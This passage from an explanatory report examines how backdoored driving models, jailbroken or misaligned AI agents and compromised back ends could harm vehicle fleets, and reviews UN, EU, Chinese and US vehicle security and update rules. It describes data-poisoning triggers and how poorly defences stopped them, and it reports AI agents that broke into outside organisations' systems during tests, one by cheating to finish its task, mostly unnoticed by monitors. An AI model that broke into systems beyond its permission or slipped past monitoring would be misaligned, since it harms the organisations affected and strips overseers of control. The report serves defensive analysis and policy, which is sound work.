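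On ordinary scenes, the tampered version scored slightly better than the clean one on both the quality of its predicted images and the accuracy of its paths. A developer who tested only ordinary driving would have had no reason to suspect tampering. Tests with other road users might have revealed more, because the backdoor was not very precise. A rider in blue set off the same two errors in 24.6 percent of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4 percent, though the clean version might also have failed in some of these cases.

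Shuai and colleagues used recorded street scenes and examined the paths the system planned. No real or simulated car followed those paths, so the experiment did not measure collisions. The system used only a front camera, whereas a robotaxi with lidar has a second way to detect a rider. The researchers tried one kind of trigger on one system and tested no defences. The clean version's 12.5 percent failure rate also suggests that this system was far below the standard of a working robotaxi.

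In the other experiment, the driving program's decisions did control a simulated car. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, trained driving programs on recorded journeys and tampered with 10 percent of the data. A certain pattern of movement by nearby cars then triggered the program to turn left suddenly or brake. The simulator gave the program a clean description of its surroundings instead of raw sensor data.

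In the main test, which used the sudden left turn, the car failed to reach its destination in 56 to 100 percent of runs when the trigger appeared, depending on the pattern and the difficulty of the roads. Without the trigger, the tampered programs failed in 0 to 34 percent of runs and clean ones in 0 to 23 percent, so the tampering made normal driving somewhat worse, but not enough to stand out clearly.

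The attack's effect also depended on the training method. Chen and colleagues tried it on a program trained to imitate the recorded driving. On the hardest roads, the program failed about as often with the trigger (31 percent of runs) as without it (35 percent), but the trigger made it stray almost twelve times as far from an untampered program's path. On the easiest roads, the trigger raised its failures from 33 to 90 percent of runs. The program also drove poorly to begin with, so training by imitation is an unattractive defence.

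The researchers then tested two proper defences. The first smooths the recorded movements of vehicles before training, to weaken any unusual pattern. It reduced failures from sudden braking from 100 percent to between 21 and 31 percent, but the sudden left turn still caused a failure in every run. The second limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise. It prevented no failures of either kind, apparently because the tampered examples did not change the weights in an unusual way.

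Both attacks require access to the training data. Chen and colleagues consider an outside firm that a developer pays to label its recordings, a common arrangement. Shuai and colleagues consider developers who build on recordings or models from elsewhere. A company that collects its own data and labels it with software, as Waymo does for at least part of its data, gives fewer outsiders a chance to tamper, but it still has to trust its employees and its labelling software.

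Signatures and trials on a few vehicles would probably miss a backdoor, as they would other harmful software that a developer had unknowingly approved. But a separate safety check in the car could detect the rider in the road without any information about the trigger, if it had its own sensors or its own software for interpreting sensor data. A check that relied on the tampered model to detect the rider would approve the same dangerous path.

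## Could a compromised or misaligned AI cause harm through a fleet?

Yes, but the evidence is weakest for the worst harms. Whole fleets have stopped in traffic by accident, and researchers have reached huge numbers of cars through a single back end. Nobody has publicly shown that an intruder can make a whole fleet steer or brake wrongly, and no AI system is publicly known to have commanded vehicles without permission.

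The argument that this could happen, and could hurt people, has four premises:

1. An AI system obtains access to a fleet's controls, or already has it.
2. That access reaches many vehicles.
3. Safeguards fail to stop the system in time.
4. The physical effect is serious.

Harm requires all four, so its probability is a product, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(1)\times P(2\mid 1)\times P(3\mid 1,2)\times P(4\mid 1,2,3)$$

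Giving each of the four premises a 10 percent chance puts the danger at 1 in 10,000, but that is too low if the AI system's access makes the later premises more likely. A stolen customer login reaches one car, whereas an account that releases updates can reach nearly the whole fleet with files that pass the signature checks. For an account like that, the second premise might deserve 80 percent and the third 50 percent, which raises the danger to 1 in 250, leaving the other two at 10 percent. These numbers are invented and nobody has data for the real ones, but the danger clearly depends a lot on what kind of access the AI system has.

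### Breaking in, or already being inside

An AI system outside the company has to break in the way any hacker does, such as by finding a flaw, stealing a password or deceiving an employee. This used to take specialist knowledge of vehicles. Mobility Engineering's *AI Excites and Scares Cybersecurity Professionals at WCX* (2026) reports that Louis Nguyen of the engineering firm FEV told WCX, an engineering conference, that attackers with only a cursory knowledge of cars could now get the rest of what they need to know from an AI agent. Others on his panel agreed. The panelists work in vehicle security, so their opinion is informed, but they offered no measurements.

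In July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during testing, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes.

Experts disagreed about whether OpenAI's agent had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had done what it was asked to do, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word for behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not in the sense of a model developing malicious goals of its own. The sense Hobbhahn accepted is the one that matters for a fleet, because a passenger is no safer if the system endangering the car is only trying to finish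 a task. However, OpenAI had loosened its usual safeguards for the test, so the incident is weaker evidence about AI systems in ordinary use.

An AI system that already works for a carmaker may satisfy the first premise because the company gave it an account. Misuse is also harder to recognise, since a trusted system sends orders every day, so only their content or number might look odd.

The first premise is certainly true of driving models, which steer the cars, but uncertain for AI in the back end, because the number of AI systems with accounts there is not publicly known.

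Outsiders can also take over a trusted AI system. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a review of the risks of AI systems that act in the physical world, cites experiments showing that AI-controlled four-legged robots and driving assistants are vulnerable to jailbreaking, in which someone words a request so that the model ignores its safety training. An attacker who jailbroke an AI system in a fleet's back end could use the access it already had and would not need a password.

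### AI and the search for software flaws in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. By June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic announced about 150 more participants (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

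Vehicles do not seem to have been a priority. Anthropic named no carmaker among its launch partners, although it did name Google and Nvidia, which both supply software for cars. The industries it listed for the second group included power, water and healthcare, but not vehicles. A group of 150 organisations could still include a carmaker or one of its suppliers.

The most direct link to vehicles is the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software that carmakers use. In *Strategic Security Update*, Gallian told the foundation's working group on software-defined vehicles that Eclipse had taken part in Glasswing from the start and would notify projects about flaws. She reported no findings.

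AI has also examined general-purpose code used in cars, such as curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, but only one was real, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). That is a modest result, but curl is a hard test because its developers had already published 188 flaws and had written and rewritten the average line about four times. Much of the code in cars has had fewer readers, so a model might well find more vulnerabilities there.

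OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, is a more impressive case. Its maintainers published 12 flaws in January 2026, some of them years old, and the company AISLE said its automated analyser had found them all. *The Reality Check of AI-Turbocharged Vulnerabilities* (Maimon, 2026) warns that flaws in such a basic component can spread to connected products and their updates. Maimon, whose employer Upstream sells security to the vehicle industry, also cites an analysis of 39 flaws published in ten days that spring. Of these, 18 were in automotive or embedded software, but he does not say that AI found any of the 18.

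Security contests also uncover many flaws in vehicle technology. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that hackers at Pwn2Own Automotive in January 2026 earned $1,047,000 for 76 flaws, including several in electric car chargers. It is unclear how much AI helped the hackers.

In *CyberLLM*, Petrovic, Jeddou and Ben Fraj (2026) tested whether AI could find flaws in vehicle code. They wrote nine programs of the kind that run on control units and planted 47 flaws in them. Fixed rules alone found 34 percent of the flaws. Adding a language model raised the share to about 70 percent, with no false alarms on clean code. The system might do much worse on a real car, where control units contain far more code and nobody knows the flaws in advance.

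CyberLLM can also carry out repairs. A company that used such a system for defence would give an AI the power to change its vehicles' software, which is the sort of access the first premise describes. Petrovic and colleagues recognised this danger and made the system work within fixed safety rules.

AI has found flaws in code used in cars, but none of these reports describes one that gave anyone control of a vehicle.

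Finding more flaws helps defenders only if they can fix them. Anthropic says that the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching the flaws. Cars are especially slow to patch, because suppliers own some of the components and, as Maimon points out, some systems have been in production for 10 to 15 years. Owners can also delay repairs. In July 2026, a company released a fix for its vulnerable anti-theft device, which dealers had installed in about two million cars. UC San Diego (2026) reports that installing the fix requires downloading an app, and that many owners don't know their car is vulnerable.

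In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. It warned that these companies might release the models without safeguards against misuse. Most cars now on the road will still be in use by then, many with much the same software.

### From one vehicle to many

The evidence for the second premise is good. On November 20, 2024, Shubham Shah and Sam Curry found a flaw in Subaru's connected-car service. Curry writes in *Hacking Subaru* that the flaw gave them access to all vehicles and customer accounts in the United States, Canada and Japan. An attacker could have started, stopped, locked, unlocked or located any of the cars, and retrieved a year of its location history.

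Curry calls this "unrestricted targeted access". It is targeted because an intruder who can pick any car still has to send each one a command. The back end might block a sudden flood of commands. Researchers normally test such flaws on one or two cars with the owners' consent, so their work cannot show what would happen if someone tried to command a whole fleet.

According to IT-Online, researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky gained full control of one manufacturer's telematics infrastructure during a 2025 audit and found a command for updating firmware, the software built into a device. This access could be more dangerous than control over customers' accounts.

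An AI system with the authority to release updates could reach as many vehicles as the companies themselves can. The best evidence of that reach is the companies' own updates. Jeep's faulty update may have reached more than 24,000 cars in the United States within days, and Waymo once replaced the driving software in its whole affected fleet in under two weeks.

### Would anyone stop it in time?

People would soon notice a fleet that had gone wrong. In Wuhan, police began getting calls about stopped robotaxis the same evening, but by then the cars were already blocking roads. To prevent the harm, a person or program would have to detect the problem before the vehicles acted on the command.

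The July disclosures suggest that a carmaker might not notice an AI entering its systems. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. Anthropic had not noticed either. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the earliest incidents took place in April and that Anthropic found them only after OpenAI's disclosure, when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. A carmaker might monitor its back end more closely than these organisations monitored their systems, but there is no public evidence that carmakers in general do.

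Each step an AI agent takes can look harmless, which is part of the difficulty. OpenAI has since added monitoring that covers an agent's whole sequence of actions, and Stephen Casper of Harvard told Stokel-Walker that this should already have been standard. Fleets need the same kind of monitoring. An order to unlock one car is ordinary, so a filter that checked orders one at a time would also let through ten thousand of them in a minute.

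Safeguards inside the car are more robust against remote commands. If a car obeys a certain command only when parked, that rule applies no matter who sent the command. But an update could remove the rule, and Jeep's faulty update got past whatever checks the company had.

The WCX panel discussed whether software-defined vehicles would be easier to defend. Wills Frantz, who is responsible for over-the-air updates at Ford, said these vehicles expose more of their systems to attack, including driver assistance, but allow much stronger central control than today's fragmented designs. Hojun Choi of Hyundai added that manufacturers can repair them quickly by remote update. Victor Murray of the Southwest Research Institute expected a steep rise in attacks but thought better defences would make the change "a net positive". These are good arguments when the threat comes from outside, but stronger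 central control would make things worse if an AI system in charge of it misbehaved.

### Three kinds of physical harm

If a fleet's central control were compromised or misaligned, its vehicles might fail to start, stop in traffic or move incorrectly. There is strong evidence that a manufacturer's systems can keep cars from starting. GM offers a command that prevents an engine from restarting, and some Jeeps would not move after the October 2025 update. A car that doesn't start endangers people mostly indirectly. Its owner may find another way to travel, but someone who urgently needs a hospital could come to harm. If every car of a popular make failed to start on the same morning, many people would be in that position at once.

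Vehicles stopping in traffic can be more dangerous, and there is also strong evidence that whole fleets can do so. Large numbers of robotaxis stopped in Wuhan and in San Francisco, where one delayed an ambulance, and Jeeps lost power on the road. None of these cases is known to have been deliberate, so they are much better evidence of what happens when a fleet stops than of how easily an AI system could stop one. At least one manufacturer, GM, has built a command into its back end that can slow a moving car, one car at a time.

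The worst outcome would be vehicles that steer, brake or accelerate wrongly, and the direct evidence that this is possible comes from attacks on single cars. The 2015 attack that Öz describes interfered with the driving functions of one Jeep. More recently, WardsAuto reported that PlaxidityX, a security company that sells protection against such attacks, said it had taken control of safety-critical systems in one electric car that was about to enter series production.

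Some flaws could affect many car models. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) describes seven previously unknown flaws in new standards for communication between a car's computers. These flaws could let attackers take control of driver-assistance functions. The core rules for sending messages and handling errors also keep every known weakness of the older versions. But a flaw in a car's internal communication does not by itself give an attacker remote access to the car.

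The evidence for whole fleets is indirect. Waymo's vehicles shared a fault in handling closed freeway lanes, but it was unintended, and the experiments with tampered driving models involved no real vehicles. Together, these make deliberate, fleet-wide misdriving a reasonable concern, but they fall far short of demonstrating it.

### What could a guarantee cover?

AI researcher Steve Omohundro has warned that malicious people and AI systems are both likely to try to exploit self-driving cars in unfamiliar ways. In an online discussion with AI risk researcher David Manheim, he argued that a safety analysis has to cover software, hardware, road rules and laws together, because an attacker might exploit the way they interact. He wants formal models of each, and mathematical proof that the whole system meets its safety criteria. Manufacturers would then supply computer-checkable certificates of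 the analysis.

Manheim agreed that guarantees could do a lot, but only for the vehicle's own behaviour, in which he included causing damage, blocking roads and going somewhere other than the intended destination. He thought that existing proposals for mathematical driving rules already ruled out some of what worried Omohundro. For cars that someone had subverted, he suggested combining guarantees about hardware and software with a check that would prevent the car from starting unless it ran only trusted code.

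He did not think a vehicle's guarantees should cover every crime that might be committed with it. He argued that if a system counts as safe only when nobody can misuse it, the only safe AI would be one powerful enough to control everything. He also did not want a car that won't run because its software has classified the passenger as guilty of an unrelated crime. He thought other systems should detect terrorism, and that people have to accept some trade-off between freedom and safety.

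That division seems sensible, and bad central control could cause every vehicle behaviour on Manheim's list. His check for trusted code has the same weakness as signatures, since a car would still accept harmful code that the manufacturer had approved. The lock could also stop every car from starting if a faulty update made them all fail the check, though that would usually be better than having them misbehave on the road.

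Omohundro's broader approach could in principle catch bad code that people had approved, provided the proof covered what the code makes the car do and not just who signed it. Proofs about behaviour are difficult because they need a model of the road and everyone on it. If that model is inaccurate, a certified car may still behave in ways the proof ruled out.

### Gaps in policy

Perlo and colleagues compared the risks of AI systems in the physical world with policies in the United States, the European Union and Britain. They found that the policies at least partly cover both malicious and accidental physical harm from autonomous vehicles. They consider cars easier to regulate than most robots, partly because cars usually stay on roads.

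They were more critical of the rules for machines already in use. They found the rules on monitoring unclear or lacking in detail, and could not tell whether users, governments or private bodies were supposed to do it. They also raised the possibility that the monitor might itself be an AI system. EU machinery rules require manufacturers to keep data about safety decisions for a year, while the AI Act requires at least six months. Without such records, investigators would struggle to tell a misaligned AI system from a hacked one or an ordinary fault.

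EU machinery rules also require that people always be able to correct a machine to keep it safe. Perlo and colleagues ask whether this means adjusting its actions as it works, sending it new software or something else. The rules have exceptions for autonomous vehicles, but the same question arises for a fleet, since a channel for remote corrections could also carry harmful commands.

Perlo and colleagues recommend that governments require safety tests and certification before such systems go into public use. They want the tests to cover resistance to jailbreaking and other attacks, and whether a system stays within the conditions it was designed for. These tests would help with known weaknesses, but would help less with a system that behaved well only during testing or that somebody altered after certification.

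One weakness of the classification is that it lists misaligned behaviour under accidental harm, next to hardware faults. Unlike a broken sensor, an AI agent pursuing a task might look for a way round a safety check, as OpenAI found in July 2026. Tests designed for accidents may therefore miss misaligned behaviour.

### Reasons for doubt

Carmakers use different systems, so no single AI system could command all the world's cars. This limits how much damage one failure could do, but one large manufacturer's fleet is big enough to cause serious trouble in a city. Some manufacturers also share suppliers. ReversingLabs reports that Curry and other researchers found that several makes relied on SiriusXM for connected services. The companies had set the service up in different ways, which offered some protection, and Curry found no "universal way to interface with it".

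Most cars also still have drivers, who can often resist a bad command or roll to the side of the road. This is a strong objection to fears of mass crashes, but a weaker one to fears of disabled cars, since a driver can do nothing about a car that won't start. Driverless fleets are currently small, and the very large fleets have drivers. The objection will weaken if Waymo reaches its planned 20,000 cars and other companies' driverless fleets grow as well.

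The lack of any public case of an AI system commanding vehicles without permission also deserves some weight, because attacks on vehicles in general are publicly reported. Upstream counted 494 cybersecurity incidents in the sector in 2025, according to Techtime's *Model Poisoning and AI Manipulation* (2026). At WCX, Murray mentioned a similar figure of 400 attacks and called it "an incredibly small number" compared with the millions of vehicles manufacturers produce.

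However, AI agents that can break into real systems by themselves are very new, so there has been little time for a case to occur. If an event has not happened in *T* years, statisticians estimate that its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*T* a year. After one year without a case, the rate could therefore be as high as three cases a year, and it would take 30 years without one to lower that limit to one case per decade. The estimate also assumes that the rate is constant and that every case becomes public. Neither assumption is safe, because AI is improving quickly and victims may not notice that an AI system has broken in.

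Finally, an AI system that wanted to hurt people and could choose freely among targets would probably have easier means than cars. This matters less for a system that already works for a fleet operator, because vehicles may be the only physical things it can control. And if the system endangers people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, it isn't choosing among means of harm.

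## What do the rules on vehicle security and updates require?

In Europe, a carmaker must show the authorities that it manages security risks and software updates properly, and must keep watching for attacks after it sells the cars. China is preparing a rule on how a driverless car must behave when it loses its connection. The United States relies mostly on voluntary guidance and steps in after something has gone wrong. The UN regulations behind the European rules cover dishonest employees and stolen keys, but they don't limit how many vehicles one command or update can reach, and they don't mention AI.

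### Where the UN regulations apply

Many of the world's vehicle rules come from a United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) forum that includes countries far outside Europe. Under a 1958 treaty, member countries write common technical regulations and recognise one another's type approvals, the government permissions a manufacturer needs before selling a model. A new regulation applies in every member country that has not objected or opted out, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

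Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity and Regulation 156 covers software updates. The UN adopted them in one package, and authorities almost always audit them together, according to the software company itemis. Regulation 156 took effect on January 22, 2021.

The European Union then made both regulations compulsory in stages, on dates listed in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency. For most cars and lorries, Regulation 155 has applied to new models since July 6, 2022 and to existing models since July 7, 2024. Companies that build vehicles in small numbers had two more years. Regulation 156 has applied since July 2022 to new models whose makers change approved features by update after registration, and since July 2024 to all new models. The last group, vehicles that one company finishes on another's base, follows in July 2029.

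In Great Britain, Regulation 155 has applied to new models since June 1, 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle-security company VicOne. Connected cars from before these dates stay on the road without either approval.

### Regulation 155 and the company behind the car

Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), authorities examine a company before they approve any of its vehicle models. The company must have a cyber security management system, which is a set of documented processes for finding risks, reducing them, testing the results and responding to attacks. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. The authority can check again at any time and must withdraw the certificate if the company no longer complies, in which case the company can also lose its model approvals. Inspectors from the British agency also interview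 people during audits.

For each model, the company must then carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" that covers the car's critical parts, how they affect one another and their links to outside systems such as the back end. An annex lists threats that every company must consider, and these cover most of the known ways to get into a fleet. They include employees who abuse their access to back-end servers, intruders who enter those servers through the internet, stolen signing keys, software altered before the update process began, and misuse of remote functions such as the immobiliser.

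The countermeasures in the same annex are often too general to add much. For example, the company must apply security controls to its back end "to minimise the risk of insider attack", and to systems with remote access to guard against misuse of the immobiliser. The company chooses the controls, and the authority judges whether they are proportionate to the risk.

There is good reason to leave the choice open. A rule that prescribed a particular encryption method could force carmakers to keep using it after attackers had learned to break it, whereas a duty to manage risk does not go out of date. But two carmakers can both comply even if one is far better protected than the other, and buyers can't easily tell which one that is, because companies may give the authorities sensitive details in confidence.

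The authority also tests a vehicle of each model, concentrating on the risks that the company's assessment rated as high. These tests should catch a poor barrier between the entertainment system and the brakes, but they are much less likely to catch a mistake on a server. For example, Shubham Shah and Sam Curry got into two carmakers' login systems through a console that still had its default password, which no test of a car would have revealed. The authority depends mainly on documents and interviews to assess the back end.

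After approval, the company must continually monitor its cars for attacks, including cars it has already sold. It must be able to detect attacks from the cars' data and logs, within limits set by drivers' privacy rights, and must deal with serious threats "within a reasonable timeframe". It must report the results to the authority at least once a year, or more often "if relevant", but the regulation sets no deadline for reporting a particular attack. A fleet-wide attack could be over within hours, so the company's own monitoring matters far more than the report.

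Cars must also record enough data for investigators to analyse an attack. These records would show that a harmful command had arrived and perhaps which account had sent it, but investigators would also need good back-end logs to find out who or what was using the account. The annex calls for companies to log actions and access, but only those connected with managing security functions.

These duties last until the last car of a model has left the road, which may be decades after production ends. In May 2026, Germany asked the forum what legal basis such long duties have and what happens if a manufacturer goes out of business and can't fulfil them, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises the UN's working papers. If a bankrupt carmaker's servers stay online, they can still be used to command its connected cars, but nobody may be left to guard the servers or repair the software.

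Another dispute is over whether one authority should do all the checking. A carmaker can get its company certificate from one country's authority and its model approvals from another's. In May 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Britain proposed requiring the same authority to issue both, so that one body checks both the company and its models. According to an earlier paper on the idea, the change could have "huge consequences" for carmakers that work with several authorities.

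### Regulation 156 and the path of an update

UN Regulation 156 on software updates (UN, 2021) requires a carmaker to have a software update management system, with a certificate that lasts up to three years.

Before release, the company identifies the cars that should receive the update and checks that the update is compatible with their last known hardware and software. It looks for other systems in the car that depend on the steering software. Then it works out whether the update changes anything that the authorities examined when they approved the model. If the change affects the car's technical performance, the company must notify the approval authority, which can accept the change or demand a new test report. The company also records the update's purpose, the functions it may affect and the conditions for installing it.

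A car may install an over-the-air update only if it has enough power to finish the installation and to recover from a failure. If installing the update while the car is moving could be dangerous, the company must make sure nobody can drive the car until the installation is finished. If an update fails or is interrupted, the car must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state.

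Before an update, the company must also be able to tell the user the reason for it, any changes to how the car works, how long installation will take and which functions will be unavailable in the meantime. Afterwards, it must be able to tell the user whether the update worked. Regulation 156 does not require the user's consent, though. Its definition of a user also includes employees of a fleet manager or of the manufacturer, so a robotaxi operator could comply by informing its own staff without telling passengers.

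Each set of approved software can have its own identification number, or RXSWIN, in which X stands for the number of the relevant UN regulation. Steering comes under Regulation 79, so the steering software would have an R79SWIN. The company keeps a register of the software versions under each number, with data such as hashes for checking that nobody has altered them. An inspector can plug into the car's diagnostic socket, read the number and compare it with the register. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) describes a revision of the provisions on these numbers, which the forum has since adopted. GlobalAutoRegs reports that 42 of the 43 parties present voted in favour and none voted against.

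The Jeep update of October 2025 is a useful test of these rules, although they did not apply to it because the cars were in North America. The update changed one control unit and disrupted another. Regulation 156 addresses this problem by requiring a process for identifying such dependencies, but a company with a process can still overlook a dependency. The rule about returning to the previous software might not have helped either, because it covers updates that fail or are interrupted, whereas some of the Jeeps installed the new software and lost power later, on the road.

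The rules also leave the company to assess whether an update affects an approved system. If it wrongly concludes that the update does not, the authority may not examine the software before drivers receive it. Carmakers have a legitimate reason to want this discretion, because sending every small repair to the authority would delay urgent security fixes. But a company that let an AI system write these assessments would give the AI some influence over whether any outsider examined the AI's own work.

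### The ISO standards behind the regulations

The two regulations state what a company must achieve, and two international standards describe how engineers can do it. The Vehicle Certification Agency says that Regulation 155 corresponds closely to ISO/SAE 21434, which covers cybersecurity engineering, and that the nearest standard to Regulation 156 is ISO 24089, which covers software update engineering.

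The cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, is especially useful for dealing with suppliers. Only a vehicle manufacturer can obtain approval under Regulation 155, so a company that writes brake software never answers to the authorities directly. The manufacturer has to pass the security requirements on to it, usually through a contract. One clause of the standard explains how a manufacturer and supplier can divide the work and record who is responsible for each part. The agency warns suppliers that different carmakers may have different requirements.

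The UN regulations do not require either standard. The forum publishes interpretation documents that refer to the standards and suggest what evidence would satisfy an authority. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) describes the update standard as non-mandatory guidance. A carmaker may follow other methods if it can persuade the authority that they work, though a shared standard makes an audit easier for both sides.

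### What the two regulations leave out

The rules were written to guard against hackers and careless companies, so they cover some of the dangers from AI better than others. The table quotes the most relevant clause on each of four subjects.

| Subject | Regulation 155 (security) | Regulation 156 (updates) |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on a whole fleet | No clause. Paragraph 2.9 defines risk as harm "to the organization or to an individual" | No clause on staged release. Paragraph 7.1.1.6 requires a way to "identify target vehicles" but does not limit their number |
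| Approved but harmful updates | No specific clause. Annex 5 (M23) calls for "Cybersecurity testing with adequate coverage" | Paragraph 7.1.2.5 requires confirmation that the update "successfully passed verification and validation procedures" |
| Insiders | Annex 5 (1.1) lists "Abuse of privileges by staff (insider attack)" | Not named. Paragraph 7.1.3.1 requires protection against "manipulation before the update process is initiated" |
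| AI systems that can release updates | No clause | No clause. Paragraph 7.1.4.2 requires a skilled person only if the update needs "a specific skilled or complex action" |

The missing clause on fleets matters most for harms that look small in a single car. A company that assesses one vehicle may reasonably rate a sudden but controlled stop as a minor risk, but 1,000 cars stopping together can block ambulances. The threat list includes an attack that disables a back-end server that vehicles rely on, and the company must have recovery measures for critical servers. But the rules don't require it to estimate what would happen to a city's traffic, or to send an update to 1,000 cars before sending it to a million.

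To guard against harmful updates, Regulation 156 rightly requires evidence that somebody tested the software. The company does the testing and decides how much is enough, although the authority can examine whether the company's methods are appropriate.

The lack of any mention of AI is less serious than it looks, because Regulation 155 requires companies to consider "any other relevant risk" as well as the listed threats. The regulation defines a risk as a threat that exploits a vulnerability, and it defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness in an asset or in a protective measure. An account that can command a whole fleet without a second approval is arguably such a weakness, so an AI system could pose a relevant risk even when it uses its own account. Companies must also limit users' access to what they need, wherever this is relevant to a risk they have identified, and they could apply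 the same limit to AI systems today. An authority could therefore already ask a carmaker which of its AI systems can release updates or send commands, but it is not required to.

### The UN's new rules for driverless cars

On June 24, 2026, the same forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, in two texts (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). Regulation 185 is for the countries that recognise one another's approvals under the 1958 treaty. Global Technical Regulation 26, under a separate 1998 agreement, gives other countries, including the United States and China, a common text to build into their own law.

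The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). As of early December 2026, member countries could still block Regulation 185. The United Nations notified them of it on July 30, and it fails if more than a fifth of them object within six months. So many objections seem unlikely. In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, said Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States had endorsed the global text.

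A manufacturer will have to run an audited safety management system and produce structured evidence that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it must test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. It must also monitor the vehicles in service, report on their performance and equip them to store driving data. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets similar rules for fully automated vehicles in the EU, and a March 2026 version is in force.

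The new UN rules are less clear about remote control. According to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, Regulation 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, an order that disables the automated driving features until somebody lifts it. Countries could not agree on definitions of "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", and a later proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would explain that the two terms were never meant to differ in meaning.

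Remote termination needs a careful definition because it could stop a fleet. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists it among the reasons a car may enter its "mitigated risk condition", the UN's counterpart to the minimal risk condition. An operator needs this command to withdraw cars with a dangerous fault. But anyone else who could send it to every car at once, or an AI system that sent it by mistake, could cause a blockage like those in Wuhan and San Francisco.

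In April 2026, Britain pointed out a related gap in Regulation 155. Carmakers must manage risks from their suppliers, but a robotaxi operator that buys their cars is a customer. Hackers who broke into the operator's systems might send the cars unauthorised requests, and the regulation does not define how anyone should manage that risk. Britain suggested that manufacturers identify the dangers and tell operators the minimum security they expect on any workstation connected to the driving system. That would be a sensible start, but it is weaker than having an authority inspect the operator.

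The working groups have also begun to discuss AI. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system, based on the ones for security and updates. It would cover a model's training data, development, testing and monitoring, and how a company controls changes to the model. One attraction for industry is that manufacturers would save time because they would not need a new approval for every model update. But outsiders would lose an opportunity to examine a change that could affect every car using the model.

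Japan has raised the concern that investigators may struggle to reproduce the decisions of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles the whole driving task, or to trace the cause of an accident. It proposed that countries identify the issues before considering amendments. The Dutch and Japanese proposals mainly concern how companies build and control AI models. If countries chose to limit what an AI system in the back end may release or command, that limit would fit under the Dutch proposal's heading of change control.

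### China's draft rule on lost connections

China has gone further in addressing the weakness the Wuhan failure seemed to expose. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported in June that the industry ministry was preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements for level 3 and level 4 driving systems. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reported that by then officials had finished drafting the standard, which was going through approval.

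According to FintecDaily, the June 16 draft requires a driving system to choose and carry out a reasonable response with its own equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The system may not leave the problem to remote staff. FintecDaily links this rule to the Wuhan failure and says the cars had lost contact with the back end and were programmed to stop where they were. Baidu has not confirmed this explanation.

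The draft rule would clearly help in an ordinary network failure, and it would remove one easy way for an attacker to stop a fleet, which is to cut its connection. Much would depend on what inspectors accept as reasonable. A car can stop in a live lane by itself, and the rule would achieve little if it allowed that on an elevated ring road.

A car that can look after itself offline will not necessarily refuse a harmful order that its own operator sends over a working connection. To refuse one, it would also need a rule about which orders it may reject. China's authorities can also restrict operators through permits, and they reportedly did so nationwide after the Wuhan failure.

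### Guidance, recalls and permits in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, rather than seeking type approval. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), acts if a vehicle turns out to be defective. NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary, though federal restrictions on foreign vehicle software are binding.

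NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is also voluntary, and the agency is now rewriting it. GlobalAutoRegs reports that on July 31, 2026, the agency asked for public comments, which it will accept for at least a year. It plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter and then combine them. Possible chapters include remote assistance, emergency responders and the continuous monitoring of fleets, so the guidance could cover much of what went wrong in San Francisco, though companies would still be free to ignore it.

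Recalls are compulsory, whatever caused the defect. Fiat Chrysler recalled vehicles after researchers hacked a Jeep in 2015, and ten years later the company recalled others because its own update could cut their power. A recall would presumably also cover harmful code written by an AI system. Recalls also leave a public record of what failed and how many vehicles were affected, which is why so much is known about the Jeep and Waymo faults.

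But a recall usually comes after the defect has appeared on the road. The owners' Jeeps had already lost power by the time the company filed its recall papers. Recalls are also poorly suited to back-end flaws. The two carmakers whose login systems Shah and Curry entered only had to repair their own servers, and the public still does not know which companies they were.

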